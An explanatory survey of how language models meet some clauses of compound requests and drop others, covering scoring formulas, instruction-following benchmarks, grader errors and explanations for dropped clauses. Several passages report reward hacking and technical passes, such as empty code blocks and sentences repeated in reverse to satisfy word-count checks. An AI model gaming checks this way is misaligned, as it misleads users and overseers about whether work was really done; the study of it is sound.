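# How AI models satisfy one part of a compound request and neglect the rest

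## What partial compliance is and how it is scored

Partial compliance is a failure in which an AI model meets some of the requirements in a request and misses others. It occurs in language models, coding agents and image generators. The result often looks like success. For example, a letter can be fluent and on topic but lack one required line, and a reader may never notice without checking it against the request point by point. Researchers usually treat the failure as part of "instruction following" and measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with an agreed method of scoring. They ask whether models favour the easy or conspicuous parts of a request or make separate errors that add up. They also ask whether the people and programs that score the answers reward partial work.

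Suppose a shop manager asks a language model for a 100-word apology to a customer that mentions the refund, does not name the supplier and ends with the case number. The manager can check each of these four requirements separately, by counting the words, looking for the refund, searching for the supplier's name and reading the last line. The model writes a 100-word letter that promises the refund and leaves the supplier out, but ends with "Kind regards" instead of the case number. The letter meets three of the four requirements, but the colleague who files letters by case number can't use it.

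Each of those requirements is a clause, meaning one part of a request that a grader can check on its own. Papers also call clauses constraints, instructions or atoms. A grader scores the output and can be a program, a person or another model. A compound request has two or more clauses, and the answer must meet them all. Partial compliance means meeting at least one clause of a compound request and failing at least one other.

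### Two rates

The per-clause rate is the share of clauses that a model's answers meet, averaged over requests. The all-clause rate is the share of requests whose answer meets every clause. Suppose a test contains *m* requests and request *i* has *n*ᵢ clauses. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to request *i* meets its clause *j*, and 0 if it does not. Then:

$$\text{per-clause rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}$$

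$$\text{all-clause rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}$$

The all-clause formula multiplies the clause scores, so a single 0 gives the whole request a score of 0. The manager's letter adds 0.75 to the outer sum for the per-clause rate and 0 to the sum for the all-clause rate.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives both formulas for requests of equal length. *CFBench* (2024) gives the per-clause version above, which also works for requests of unequal length. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) instead pools all the clauses in the test, which gives long requests more weight. If a model meets the only clause of one request and misses all three clauses of another, averaging over requests gives 50% and pooling gives 25%.

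Papers use similar names for different measures. Zhou and colleagues' "instruction-level accuracy" is a per-clause rate, while the "instruction satisfaction rate" in *CFBench* is an all-clause rate. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "prompt-level" accuracy for the share of clauses that one answer meets, but Zhou and colleagues use it for a score that counts an answer only if it meets every clause.

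Suppose a model meets each of four clauses 90% of the time, and its misses are independent. Its per-clause rate is 90%, but its all-clause rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65.6%. Nearly all of the remaining 34.4% of answers partially comply, since only one answer in ten thousand misses all four clauses. Partial compliance can therefore be common even when a model is equally likely to meet every clause. It also becomes more common as requests get longer. With ten such clauses, the all-clause rate would be 34.9%, and measured all-clause rates do fall sharply as researchers add clauses.

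Misses need not be independent, though, and the per-clause rate on its own is silent about how they cluster. Here are four imaginary models that face requests of four clauses:

| How the misses fall | Per-clause rate | All-clause rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same clause fails in every request | 75% | 0% |
| One clause fails in every request, a different one each time | 75% | 0% |
| Each clause fails independently a quarter of the time | 75% | 31.6% |
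| A quarter of requests fail entirely, the rest succeed entirely | 75% | 75% |

With *n* clauses per request and a per-clause rate of *p*, the all-clause rate can range from 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative, to *p*.

Real models also vary across this range. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on requests with one to twelve writing rules. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of the rules but completed only 12.4% of the requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro met slightly fewer of the rules (42.1%) but completed 39.4% of the requests, because it mostly met all of a request's rules or almost none. Formatting may explain some of this pattern, since Gemini put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time, and stray reasoning in the scored text could break many rules at once.

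The two rates together still don't show which clauses a model fails. The first two rows of the table have identical scores, but only one of those models has a blind spot, and distinguishing them requires counting the failures for each clause.

### Three explanations for a dropped clause

Suppose a third of the manager's letters lack the case number. One possibility is that errors add up because the model has a separate chance of missing each clause. It missed the case number in these letters, and the word count or the refund in others. If so, the model should miss every clause at its ordinary rate, and a miss on one clause should reveal little about the rest.

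Clauses may also differ in difficulty. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) tested six models on 2,021 programming tasks. The models met over 70% of some concrete kinds of clause, such as which language or library to use, but under 40% of abstract ones, such as readable code. Three quarters of the tasks have only one clause, so competition between clauses is unlikely to explain the gap; readable code is harder to produce or harder to judge.

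The model may select clauses by salience, attending to the prominent ones and neglecting others that it could have met. A clause is salient if its position in the request, its emphasis or its visibility in the output makes it prominent to the model or the grader. For example, if a request asks for a letter with an apology and a case number, the letter would look wrong at once without the apology but fine without the case number.

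Errors that accumulate across clauses can look like a model selecting which clauses to follow. The programming benchmark paper describes models as "tending to address only part of the instruction", which sounds like a preference. The models completed 54.5% of the tasks with one clause and 18.8% of the tasks with several. But if they had a 54.5% chance of completing each clause independently, they would complete 29.7% of tasks with two clauses and 16.2% of tasks with three, so accumulated errors could account for a drop of that size.

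Showing selection requires both of two pieces of evidence. First, the model must meet the dropped clause when the request contains nothing else, which rules out plain inability. The clause may still have been dropped for reasons other than salience, since combining clauses can make one of them harder. A 100-word limit, for example, is harder to meet once the letter also has to mention a refund and a case number. Second, prominence must predict which clause the model drops when difficulty stays fixed, because a prominent clause can survive just by being easy. "Write an apology" is both the most conspicuous part of the manager's request and the part any model can do.

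The effect of a clause's position can be tested by moving it from the end of a request to the start, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether its failure rate changes. Purpura and colleagues ran a large version of this test with 4,000 prompts of up to 20 clauses from a pool of 21, sampled so that each clause appears about equally often at every place in the list. Vasileva measured how often models met each rule alone and shuffled the order of the rules in every request. Her program also rejected combinations that no text could satisfy, which matters because a model given contradictory rules must break at least one, whatever it attends to.

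The effect of a clause's visibility in the output is harder to test. An experimenter can move the case-number clause to the top of the request or put it in capitals, but cannot make its absence from the letter as noticeable as a missing apology, because that depends on what the clause asks for. The best available method is to compare different clauses that models satisfy equally often when asked for each alone, and matching them well takes a lot of data.

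### Graders, and what training does with their scores

All of these numbers depend on a grader deciding whether an answer meets a clause. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, sorts graders into programs, models and people.

A program could check most of the manager's letter. A few lines of code can count the words, search for "refund" and the supplier's name, and compare the last line with the case number. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they can also fail good answers over trivial differences. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model is asked to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If it puts the sentence in bold, the added asterisks make an exact comparison fail. They therefore scored every answer both strictly and loosely, with the loose check repeating the test after removing the asterisks, the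 first line or the last line. This accepts some good answers that the strict check rejects, but also some bad ones, since an overlong answer may fit the limit once a line is removed.

A program of this kind can't tell whether the letter sounds sorry, but a person can. Engineers also calibrate other graders against human judgement. However, people are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. When Jiang and colleagues asked three experts whether answers met every clause of a request, the experts agreed with one another 85% of the time.

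An LLM judge, a language model that reads the request and the answer and returns a verdict, is cheaper than a person and can handle open-ended text. Its accuracy depends heavily on its prompt. Jiang and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with the experts' majority vote on a sample of 100 cases. GPT-4 matched the experts 88% of the time when the prompt showed how the request had grown clause by clause and asked for a yes or no on each clause. The match fell to 67% with a standard prompt that asked for one overall score from 0 to 10, where anything above 5 counted as full compliance. The sample is small and the cut-off is generous, but a gap in this direction is expected, because an answer that makes a good overall impression can score well even if it leaves out a required detail such as a case number.

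A rubric is a checklist of criteria for one particular request, often weighted, that a judge works through item by item. A judge with a rubric can still be unreliable. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge, the open model Gemma-4-31b, with human annotations and reported an F1 score of 0.73 (F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and 1 is perfect). Such errors affect the all-clause rate most. A judge that has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each clause would pass a flawless ten-clause answer only about 60% of the time.

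The evaluator then combines the verdicts into a single score. Anthropic lists the options as weighted scoring with a threshold, a rule that every grader must pass, or a mixture, and recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. Its example is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is sensible for tracking progress, although the customer gets no refund in either case. As a compromise, *CFBench* includes a third rate, which counts an answer as a success only if it meets all the primary requirements and averages more than 60% on the secondary ones. DeepSeek-V3 scored 89.0% per clause, 64.8% on all clauses and 74.0% on this third rate.

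Developers also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a request, a grader scores each one, and training adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader may be a checking program, a judge with a rubric, or a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Where the score leaves something out, training can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without getting better at what the designers wanted to measure.

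Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found a mild case of a model meeting side conditions at the expense of the task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model using a weighted sum of clause scores as the reward. The programs that produced those scores checked only the side conditions, not the task itself. The model's score on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

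### From IFEval to rubrics

IFEval, a benchmark Zhou and colleagues released in November 2023, made program-checked clauses the standard. They attached one to three clauses to each base prompt, drawn from 25 kinds such as a word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. A language model removed illogical combinations and rephrased the rest, and the researchers then checked and edited all 541 prompts by hand. GPT-4 met 83.6% of the clauses, and met every clause in 76.9% of the prompts. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 55.8% and 43.1%. The gap between GPT-4's two scores is about what independent errors would produce, since the prompts average 1.54 clauses and 0.836 to the power 1.54 is 0.76.

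FollowBench, from the same autumn, was the first of the two to vary the number of clauses. Jiang and colleagues started from a plain request and added one clause at a time, up to five, across 820 instructions that covered content, situation, style, format and the imitation of examples. As the number of clauses rose from one to five, GPT-4's per-clause rate fell from 84.7% to 72.3%, and its all-clause rate fell from 84.7% to 61.9%. Five independent clauses at 72.3% would give an all-clause rate of only 19.8%, so the misses were concentrated in a smaller share of the answers. Answers that fell short met only about 27% of their clauses on average, which is closer to failing the request than to overlooking a detail. The design probably explains part of this, because the added "clauses" in the imitation tasks are distracting examples, and an answer either follows the right pattern or doesn't.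 GPT-4 also judged the answers to the open-ended questions, including its own.

Pyatkin and colleagues noted that by mid-2025 models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval, and they concluded that most models had overfitted to its 25 kinds of clause. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of clause, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its index of model intelligence because it no longer separated the best models. The top score on the firm's *IFBench Benchmark* page is 83.3%. Researchers still report the old tests, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses all three.

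Newer benchmarks have more clauses per request and rely on rubrics. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,645 expert-written prompts with an average of six to ten criteria each, and includes only prompts on which a model had already failed. An answer counts only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5 scored highest at 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7%. The benchmark of Goldstein and colleagues asks for whole documents with up to 80 clauses, most of them tied to particular sections, and its score is a weighted sum. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on documents with an outline. This score is closer to a per-clause rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the 77.9% on *AdvancedIF*. If each document had 20 equally weighted clauses and errors were independent, 0.96 would mean that about 44% of documents met every clause.

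## Up to twelve writing rules at once

Vasileva built the Constraint Saturation Evaluation to measure how answers fail as requests get longer. It has 4,527 prompts, each pairing a topic with one to twelve writing rules. Each rule counts as one clause of the request. There are 36 kinds of rules, and a program checks every rule in a prompt. She ran the prompts on 15 models, which produced 369,753 checks.

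One sample prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A single "e" fails the whole prompt, so the model can't use the phrase "renewable energy", which contains five. The prompts in the main test are slightly easier because they ban moderately common letters instead.

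Individual rules don't get harder as prompts get longer, because settings such as the word-count target stay in the same range. A filter removes combinations of rules that contradict each other, such as a limit of three sentences and a requirement that the first letters of the sentences spell a five-letter word. It removed about 32% of the combinations with four rules and 98% of those with twelve, so the rules in the longest prompts are unusually compatible. No program checks whether the essay is good or even on topic.

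### How quickly the rates fall

Averaged over the 15 models, the per-clause rate for a prompt with *k* rules closely follows

$$\text{per-clause rate}(k) = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added rule makes a model about 8% less likely, in relative terms, to meet any given rule. Vasileva fitted a curve to the rates for prompts with one to eight rules, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve rules to within 0.2 percentage points on average. The share of prompts in which a model meets every rule falls much faster. With eight rules, the models met 40.7% of the rules but met all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. With twelve, they met 29.2% of the rules and met all twelve in 1.4% of prompts.

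The 35-point difference at eight rules comes entirely from the rules that incomplete answers met. These answers made up 94.3% of the total, so they met an average of 37% of their rules, or about three out of eight.

GPT-5.5 did best in these results from August 2026, meeting 79.8% of the rules and completing 64.2% of the prompts. It met 98.4% of the rules when given one, 80.2% when given eight and 53.0% when given twelve. It first completed fewer than half of the prompts at seven rules, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so at six. Vasileva's conclusion that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six rules fits only the best two models. Twelve of the 15 models completed fewer than half of the prompts with three rules, and eight of those twelve completed fewer than half with two.

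The test leaves out newer models that may well do better, such as Claude Fable 5, which Epoch AI dates to 9 June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4.1 completed only 11.3% of Vasileva's prompts, but its successor, Grok 4.3, has the top score on a different test, IFBench, as listed by Artificial Analysis. The results also depend on the limit on output length, which for most models was 4,096 tokens (short chunks of text), including any reasoning before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384.

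### Whether the misses are independent

If models had a 41% chance of meeting each rule and missed rules independently, they would complete 0.41⁸ of the eight-rule prompts, or about 0.08%. The measured rate is 5.7%, some 70 times higher. Averaging over unlike models can produce this kind of gap even if failures are nearly independent, as Vasileva claims. Suppose one model meets 90% of rules and another meets 10%, both with independent misses. They meet 50% on average, and 0.5⁸ is 0.4%. But the 90% model completes 43% of the eight-rule prompts and the 10% model almost none, so their average completion rate is 21.5%.

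The 15 models differ widely, with per-clause rates at eight rules ranging from 12.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80.2% for GPT-5.5. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that. Differences between prompts probably explain some of the remaining gap, because a prompt with eight easy rules raises the average more than a prompt with eight hard ones lowers it.

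Vasileva also measured the correlation between misses directly, using the φ coefficient. For two rules in the same prompt, φ is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if the rules always fail together. She computed it separately for each model and prompt length, which removes the averaging problem, and took the median across models. The mean over 601 pairs of rules was 0.067, and 54% of the pairs had a φ within 0.05 of zero.

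The most strongly linked pairs of rules depend on the same feature of the text. A rule that sets the number of sentences and a rule that requires their first letters to spell a word have a φ of 0.50, because an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both. Pairs that depend on the same feature have an average φ of 0.113 (ignoring sign), compared with 0.058 for other pairs.

"Nearly independent" is a fair description of any two rules but a less reliable one of a whole prompt, because weak correlations between pairs can add up. Suppose the chance of success varies from answer to answer just enough to produce a φ of 0.067 between any two rules. Eight rules that each hold 41% of the time would then all hold together about 0.5% of the time, six times as often as if they were strictly independent.

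Another of her comparisons is harder to interpret. She multiplied the rules' average pass rates to predict how often models would follow every rule in a prompt. Models beat this prediction by 26 points with one rule and by about one point with twelve. The 26-point gap can't reflect how misses combine, because a prompt with one rule allows only one miss. It arises because the average pass rates include results from long prompts, where models follow each rule less often.

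Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, provide a cleaner test with older models. Their benchmark, ManyIFEval, takes 216 writing tasks from IFEval and gives each one a version with one rule, a version with two, and so on up to ten, all checked by programs. The task stays the same as the rules increase. If all ten rules were equally hard and misses were independent, the all-clause rate would be the per-clause rate to the tenth power:

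| Model, with ten rules | Per-clause rate | Tenth power | Measured all-clause rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 98% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 25% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75% | 6% | 2% |

Harada and colleagues got an even closer match by giving each rule its own success rate. Their predictions for ten-rule prompts were off by an average of 2 points when they multiplied the rates measured for each rule alongside nine others, compared with 34 points when they used the rates measured for each rule alone.

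Missing one rule reveals little about whether a model will miss the others, but each rule gets harder to follow as more are added. Separate errors adding up therefore explains only part of the failure rate. On ManyIFEval, GPT-4o followed 94% of rules when given one at a time and 85% when given ten. It followed all ten in 21% of cases, compared with the 54% (0.94¹⁰) expected if it had missed each rule independently at the single-rule rate.

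Independence also does not hold for all compound requests. In an earlier version of her study, Vasileva tested ten vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on picking out items from computer-generated scenes given up to eight conditions. In that test, φ was 0.89. A model that misread the scene failed nearly everything, and a single factor for perception explained 87.9% of the shared failures.

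### How much failed answers get right

The gap between a model's two rates shows how much partial compliance there is. Vasileva's overall results, over prompts of all lengths, include these:

| Model | Per-clause rate | All-clause rate | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 35.6% | 23.2% | 12.4 |
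| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4% | 17.3% | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 34.0 |

Llama's answers are the typical case of partial compliance, meeting a good share of the rules in a prompt but rarely all of them. Llama always used the answer tags, so formatting doesn't explain the gap.

The two smallest gaps are artifacts, as Vasileva acknowledges. Like Gemini, DeepSeek often left out the answer tags (27% of the time), so the programs also scored its reasoning, and many rules failed together.

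The averaging method also shrinks the gaps. The overall per-clause rates pool all the checks, so a twelve-rule prompt counts twelve times as much as a one-rule prompt, while the all-clause rates count each prompt once. Long prompts have lower per-clause rates, so pooling lowers the overall figure. This is how DeepSeek can have a gap of exactly zero even though it met about 12% of the rules in the longest prompts, mostly easy ones such as avoiding a particular word.

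Refusals explain some of the differences between the other models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible prompts that they failed, while the Llama models and Grok refused fewer than 1%. A refusal meets few rules, so it keeps the gap small. It is also more useful than a plausible essay that breaks five rules, because the user can see at once that something is wrong.

A language model acting as grader may miss a broken rule. Harada and colleagues compared their checking programs with GPT-4o as a judge. On prompts with five rules, the programs passed 57% of the answers and the judge passed 82%. With ten rules, the programs passed 21% and the judge 66%, so at least 44 of every 100 answers broke a rule but passed the judge.

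The scoring programs also make mistakes, mostly by marking obeyed rules as broken. Vasileva audited 55,962 failures from a version of the test with 30 kinds of rule and found that about 10% were marked wrongly. In most of these, the model's answer obeyed the rule but a comment it added did not, such as a note that it had avoided the letter "j". Scoring only the text inside the answer tags fixes this. A later audit of the full test found four more faults, and she repaired three. The fourth affects a rule that asks for items in the right order. About 27% of the failures she sampled for that rule were correct answers in an unexpected layout.

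### Which rules survive

Some rules are much hardier than others, and ease alone doesn't explain it. The rules below are all ones that models met at least 98% of the time when the prompt contained nothing else:

| Rule | Met when alone | Met across all prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of bullet points | 99% | 67% |
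| End every sentence with a different word | 99% | 59% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Make the sentence initials spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs, each with a minimum number of sentences | 100% | 40% |

Models can clearly do all of these things, so inability doesn't explain the failures. This is the first of two pieces of evidence needed to show that models select clauses by salience. The second, that prominence predicts which clauses they drop, is missing. Models do worst on the rule about the number of paragraphs, which is among the most visible features of a text, and best on the rule banning a word, whose absence nobody notices.

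The surviving rules are all easy to satisfy. A 50-word essay will usually avoid a given word without the model trying, and often digits too. Including three words takes three small steps, and no later sentence can undo them. But a count must be right at the end, and any sentence the model adds or cuts to satisfy another rule can make it wrong. Models often break ordering rules for the same reason. They put their sentences in alphabetical order 91% of the time when that was the only rule, but 44% of the time overall.

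Vasileva similarly suggests that models seem to understand some rules but break them at some point in the answer. She gave each answer a partial score for each rule, so that 48 words against a target of 50 earns 0.96. Rules with a high partial score but a low pass rate tended to decline fastest as prompts grew (a correlation of −0.58). For example, the rule against using any word twice has an average partial score of 78.6% but a pass rate of 28.4%. The ban on a letter is an exception. Models passed it only about half the time, but the pass rate held up in long prompts, and 71% of the genuine violations came in the first fifth of the answer.

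A rule's place in the prompt made almost no difference. At each prompt length, Vasileva correlated a rule's position in the shuffled list with success. The correlations averaged 0.029 in absolute value, with early rules doing better in some cases and late rules in others. There is no sign that models follow the first few rules and ignore the rest, although this kind of correlation would miss a tendency to follow rules at both ends of the list more often than those in the middle.

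Some answers passed a rule only technically. In 82.4% of the answers that passed the rule on code blocks, the model had written empty blocks. Another rule requires sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted seven sentences, counted the words and revised them, but two of the three pairs that should have matched were still off by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order, and it did something similar in 83.3% of its passes on that rule. The scoring programs accept such answers because they check only the count, so a model trained on their scores could learn to produce them more often.

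### Prompts that no text can satisfy

Vasileva also included prompts whose rules contradict each other, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". A model has to break at least one rule, so the prompts show which one it breaks. She counts 444 of them but wrote only 57 to be contradictory, covering 19 kinds of contradiction. The other 387 must come from the main set, so her filter let some impossible combinations through. She excluded them from the main results. If others remain undetected, they make long prompts look a little harder than they are.

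No model met every rule on any of these prompts. Where two rules clashed head-on, the outcome was lopsided. The table gives how often each rule survived and, in brackets, how often models met it when it was the only rule:

| Rule that models tended to keep | Rule that they tended to break |
| --- | --- |
| Include certain words: 73–100% (98%) | Avoid a letter that those words contain: 0–7% (47%) |
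| Use no digits: 84–91% (99%) | Include numbers with a given sum: 0% (49%) |
| Alternate short and long sentences: 56% (87%) | Make sentence lengths steadily rise or fall: 7% (52%) |
| List animals in the right order: 33% (65%) | Avoid "r", which all their names contain: 7% (47%) |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before: 62% (86%) | Never use a word twice: 2% (47%) |

Vasileva draws three principles from the first three rows: models prioritize concrete inclusion over abstract avoidance, prohibitions over requirements, and natural prose over imposed structure. The first two conflict, since a ban on a letter is a prohibition, yet models break it to meet a requirement. She treats the last two rows as a reversal because models kept a rule for which compliance falls quickly in long prompts, and she suggests that a model keeps the rule it has put more work into.

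The figures in brackets allow a simpler explanation. In every row, models kept the rule that they follow more often when it is given alone. This includes the supposed reversals, which rest on only three prompts each. Salience may still matter, since a missing "telephone" is easier to spot than a stray "e", but these pairs can't separate its effect from that of how easy each rule is to follow. A fair test would pair rules that models follow equally often when each is given alone.

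When prompts required words that contained a banned letter, adding two to six harmless rules changed little. Models included the words 82–89% of the time and avoided the letter at most 4% of the time. In the longer prompts, where many of the rules could not be followed together, models returned to the usual pattern, avoiding a banned word at least 90% of the time but hitting exact word counts 2–7% of the time.

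### Planning, checking and trying again

Writing a plan before answering, which should help if models drop rules because they lose track of them, made little difference in Vasileva's test of three models. The per-clause rate fell at almost the same pace as when the same models had an equal output limit but no plan. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with a plan, and succeeded on fewer than half of the prompts at seven rules instead of eight. Two of the models always wrote the plan, so ignoring the instruction does not explain their results, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote one only 56% of the time.

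The longer output limit mattered more than the plan. With it, DeepSeek first fell below half at five rules instead of three, and each added rule lowered its per-clause rate by about 12% instead of 27%. Harada and colleagues also found that allowing more reasoning helps. On their ten-rule prompts, o3-mini's all-clause rate rose from 53% at low reasoning effort to 78% at high effort. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that goes through the rules one by one before it writes, had an all-clause rate of 38%, twice that of DeepSeek-V3.

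Vasileva then gave three models their own answers back to check and revise. This raised DeepSeek's all-clause rate by 11.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 3.7, and left Claude Opus 4.7's unchanged. DeepSeek had made the most errors, so its larger gain makes sense if revision mainly fixes answers that already met almost every clause.

Allowing five attempts at each prompt helped more. A prompt counted as complete if any attempt met every rule. At best, this raised the all-clause rate by 22 to 24 points for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. If the attempts had been independent, the gain would have been 51 to 54 points. The five texts for a prompt nearly always differed, but when one failed, the others tended to fail too.

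Within an answer, misses are close to independent from one rule to the next, but they aren't independent from one attempt to the next. A model that fails a prompt once will probably fail it again, so its misses reflect consistent weaknesses on particular rules and prompts more than chance. Retries also need a reliable way to pick out the good answer. Vasileva's programs can do this for word counts and banned letters, but a user with a request about tone or content would have to read all five answers.

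### Clauses that get in each other's way

Vasileva concludes from the low φ values that clauses don't interfere with one another. If meeting one rule made another harder to meet, φ for that pair would be negative, and she found only one pair below −0.05. But her filter had already removed the combinations most likely to clash, and she tested only rules that a program can check, which excludes instructions such as being thorough or brief.

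Style rules for code can clash. Harada and colleagues gave models 500 Python programming problems with one to six style rules. When the only rule was to limit lines to 79 characters, Gemini 1.5 Pro met it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With all six rules, they met the line limit 20% and 2% of the time. Claude still met 80% of the rules overall, but it completed only 1% of the problems because nearly every answer broke the line limit.

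The likely cause is another of the six rules, which asks for the MIT License notice, although the researchers didn't test this. The standard text of that licence includes a 78-character line, which grows to 80 when a model adds "#" and a space to make it a Python comment. If the two rules conflicted every time and each set of rules were equally common, no model could complete more than 60% of the problems with four rules, 33% with five, or any with six. Claude's rates were 48%, 29% and 1%. GPT-4o completed 68% with all six, so a model can avoid the conflict, for instance by wrapping the text differently, but only if it notices the problem.

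Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, argue that such relationships are the main problem. In their view, models fail either because a clause is not salient enough and they overlook it, or because two clauses seem to conflict. Their method first splits a request into clauses and has the model write 11 answers. For each pair of clauses *i* and *j*, it then computes how much the average score on *j* drops in the answers that fully meet *i*:

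$$w_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[S_j] - \mathbb{E}[S_j \mid i \text{ met}]}{\mathbb{E}[S_j]}$$

Here *S*ⱼ is the score on clause *j*, from 0 to 1. An algorithm links the clauses into a tree with the lowest total *w*. The method treats two linked clauses as conflicting if their *w* is above 0.3, and as isolated if it is between −0.3 and 0.3. A language model then writes an extra instruction, or "bridge", for each of these links. If one clause asks for a comprehensive answer and another limits it to 200 words, the bridge might be to use sections with bullet points for the key details.

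Zhao and colleagues report 39% fewer violations with the bridges than with the plain request. The share of clauses GPT-4o satisfied rose from 78.9% to 88.7% on IFEval and from 73.2% to 83.8% on FollowBench. The researchers classed 27.3% of the clauses in their benchmarks as conflicting and 31.8% as isolated.

Their diagnosis is less convincing than their remedy. The "isolated" label means only that meeting one clause barely changes the score on the other. Independent errors would produce the same pattern, so the label doesn't show that the model overlooked anything. Most of Vasileva's pairs would also be isolated by that standard. The "conflicting" label rests on very few answers. If the model meets one clause half the time and met an unrelated clause in six of the 11 answers, *w* would exceed 0.3 by chance about one time in seven.

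Much of the gain also came from parts of the method other than the bridges. When the researchers linked the clauses directly, without the bridges, GPT-4o still scored 84.5% on IFEval, keeping over half of the improvement. It also scored 84.5% when they only asked it to reflect on whether its answer met the requirements. The bridges therefore account for about four percentage points, on models much older than Vasileva's. It is unclear how much the method helps models meet every part of a request, because the study's task-level score gives credit for clauses that an answer only partly meets.

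## Long lists of equal items, and whether position decides what is dropped

Vasileva's rules differ greatly in difficulty, and shuffling them changed almost nothing. Position is easier to study when the clauses are all alike. If a request asks for 200 things of the same kind and the model leaves out 50, difficulty explains little about which 50 it omits, so any effect of position should be easy to see.

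### Up to 500 words in one report

IFScale, the benchmark in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), asks models to write a business report that contains every word on a list. Each word has its own instruction, in the form "Include the exact word ...". The lists run from 10 to 500 words in steps of 10, and each of 20 models wrote five reports at each length. The researchers took the words from US company filings and kept the 500 that were hardest for a small language model to predict. A program searched each report for the words. The researchers reran the prompt if a model refused, wrote something incoherent or just listed the words.

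Every model included at least 92% of the words when the list had ten, but scores varied more on longer lists. The last two columns of the table give the error rate in the last third of the list divided by the error rate in the first third, so a figure above 1 means the model missed late words more often than early ones.

| Model | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words | Late/early errors, 250 words | Late/early errors, 500 words |
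| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% | 2.33 | 1.69 |
| Grok 3 | 98.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% | 1.66 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.4% | 77.2% | 42.9% | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% | 1.48 | 1.17 |

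The percentages are per-clause rates. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's misses were independent, its 98.4% rate on lists of 100 words would mean that only about 20% of those reports included every word.

Models left out most of the words they missed, rather than altering them (writing "strategic" for "strategy", for example). On lists of 500 words, every model omitted words at least four times as often as it altered them, and Llama 4 Scout did so 35 times as often. On shorter lists, many models made the two errors at closer to equal rates. The scoring exaggerates the difference a little, because a variant counts as an altered word only if it shares the first 80% of the letters. The paper's example of an alteration, "accountable" for "accountability", shares only the first nine of 14 letters and would count as an omission.

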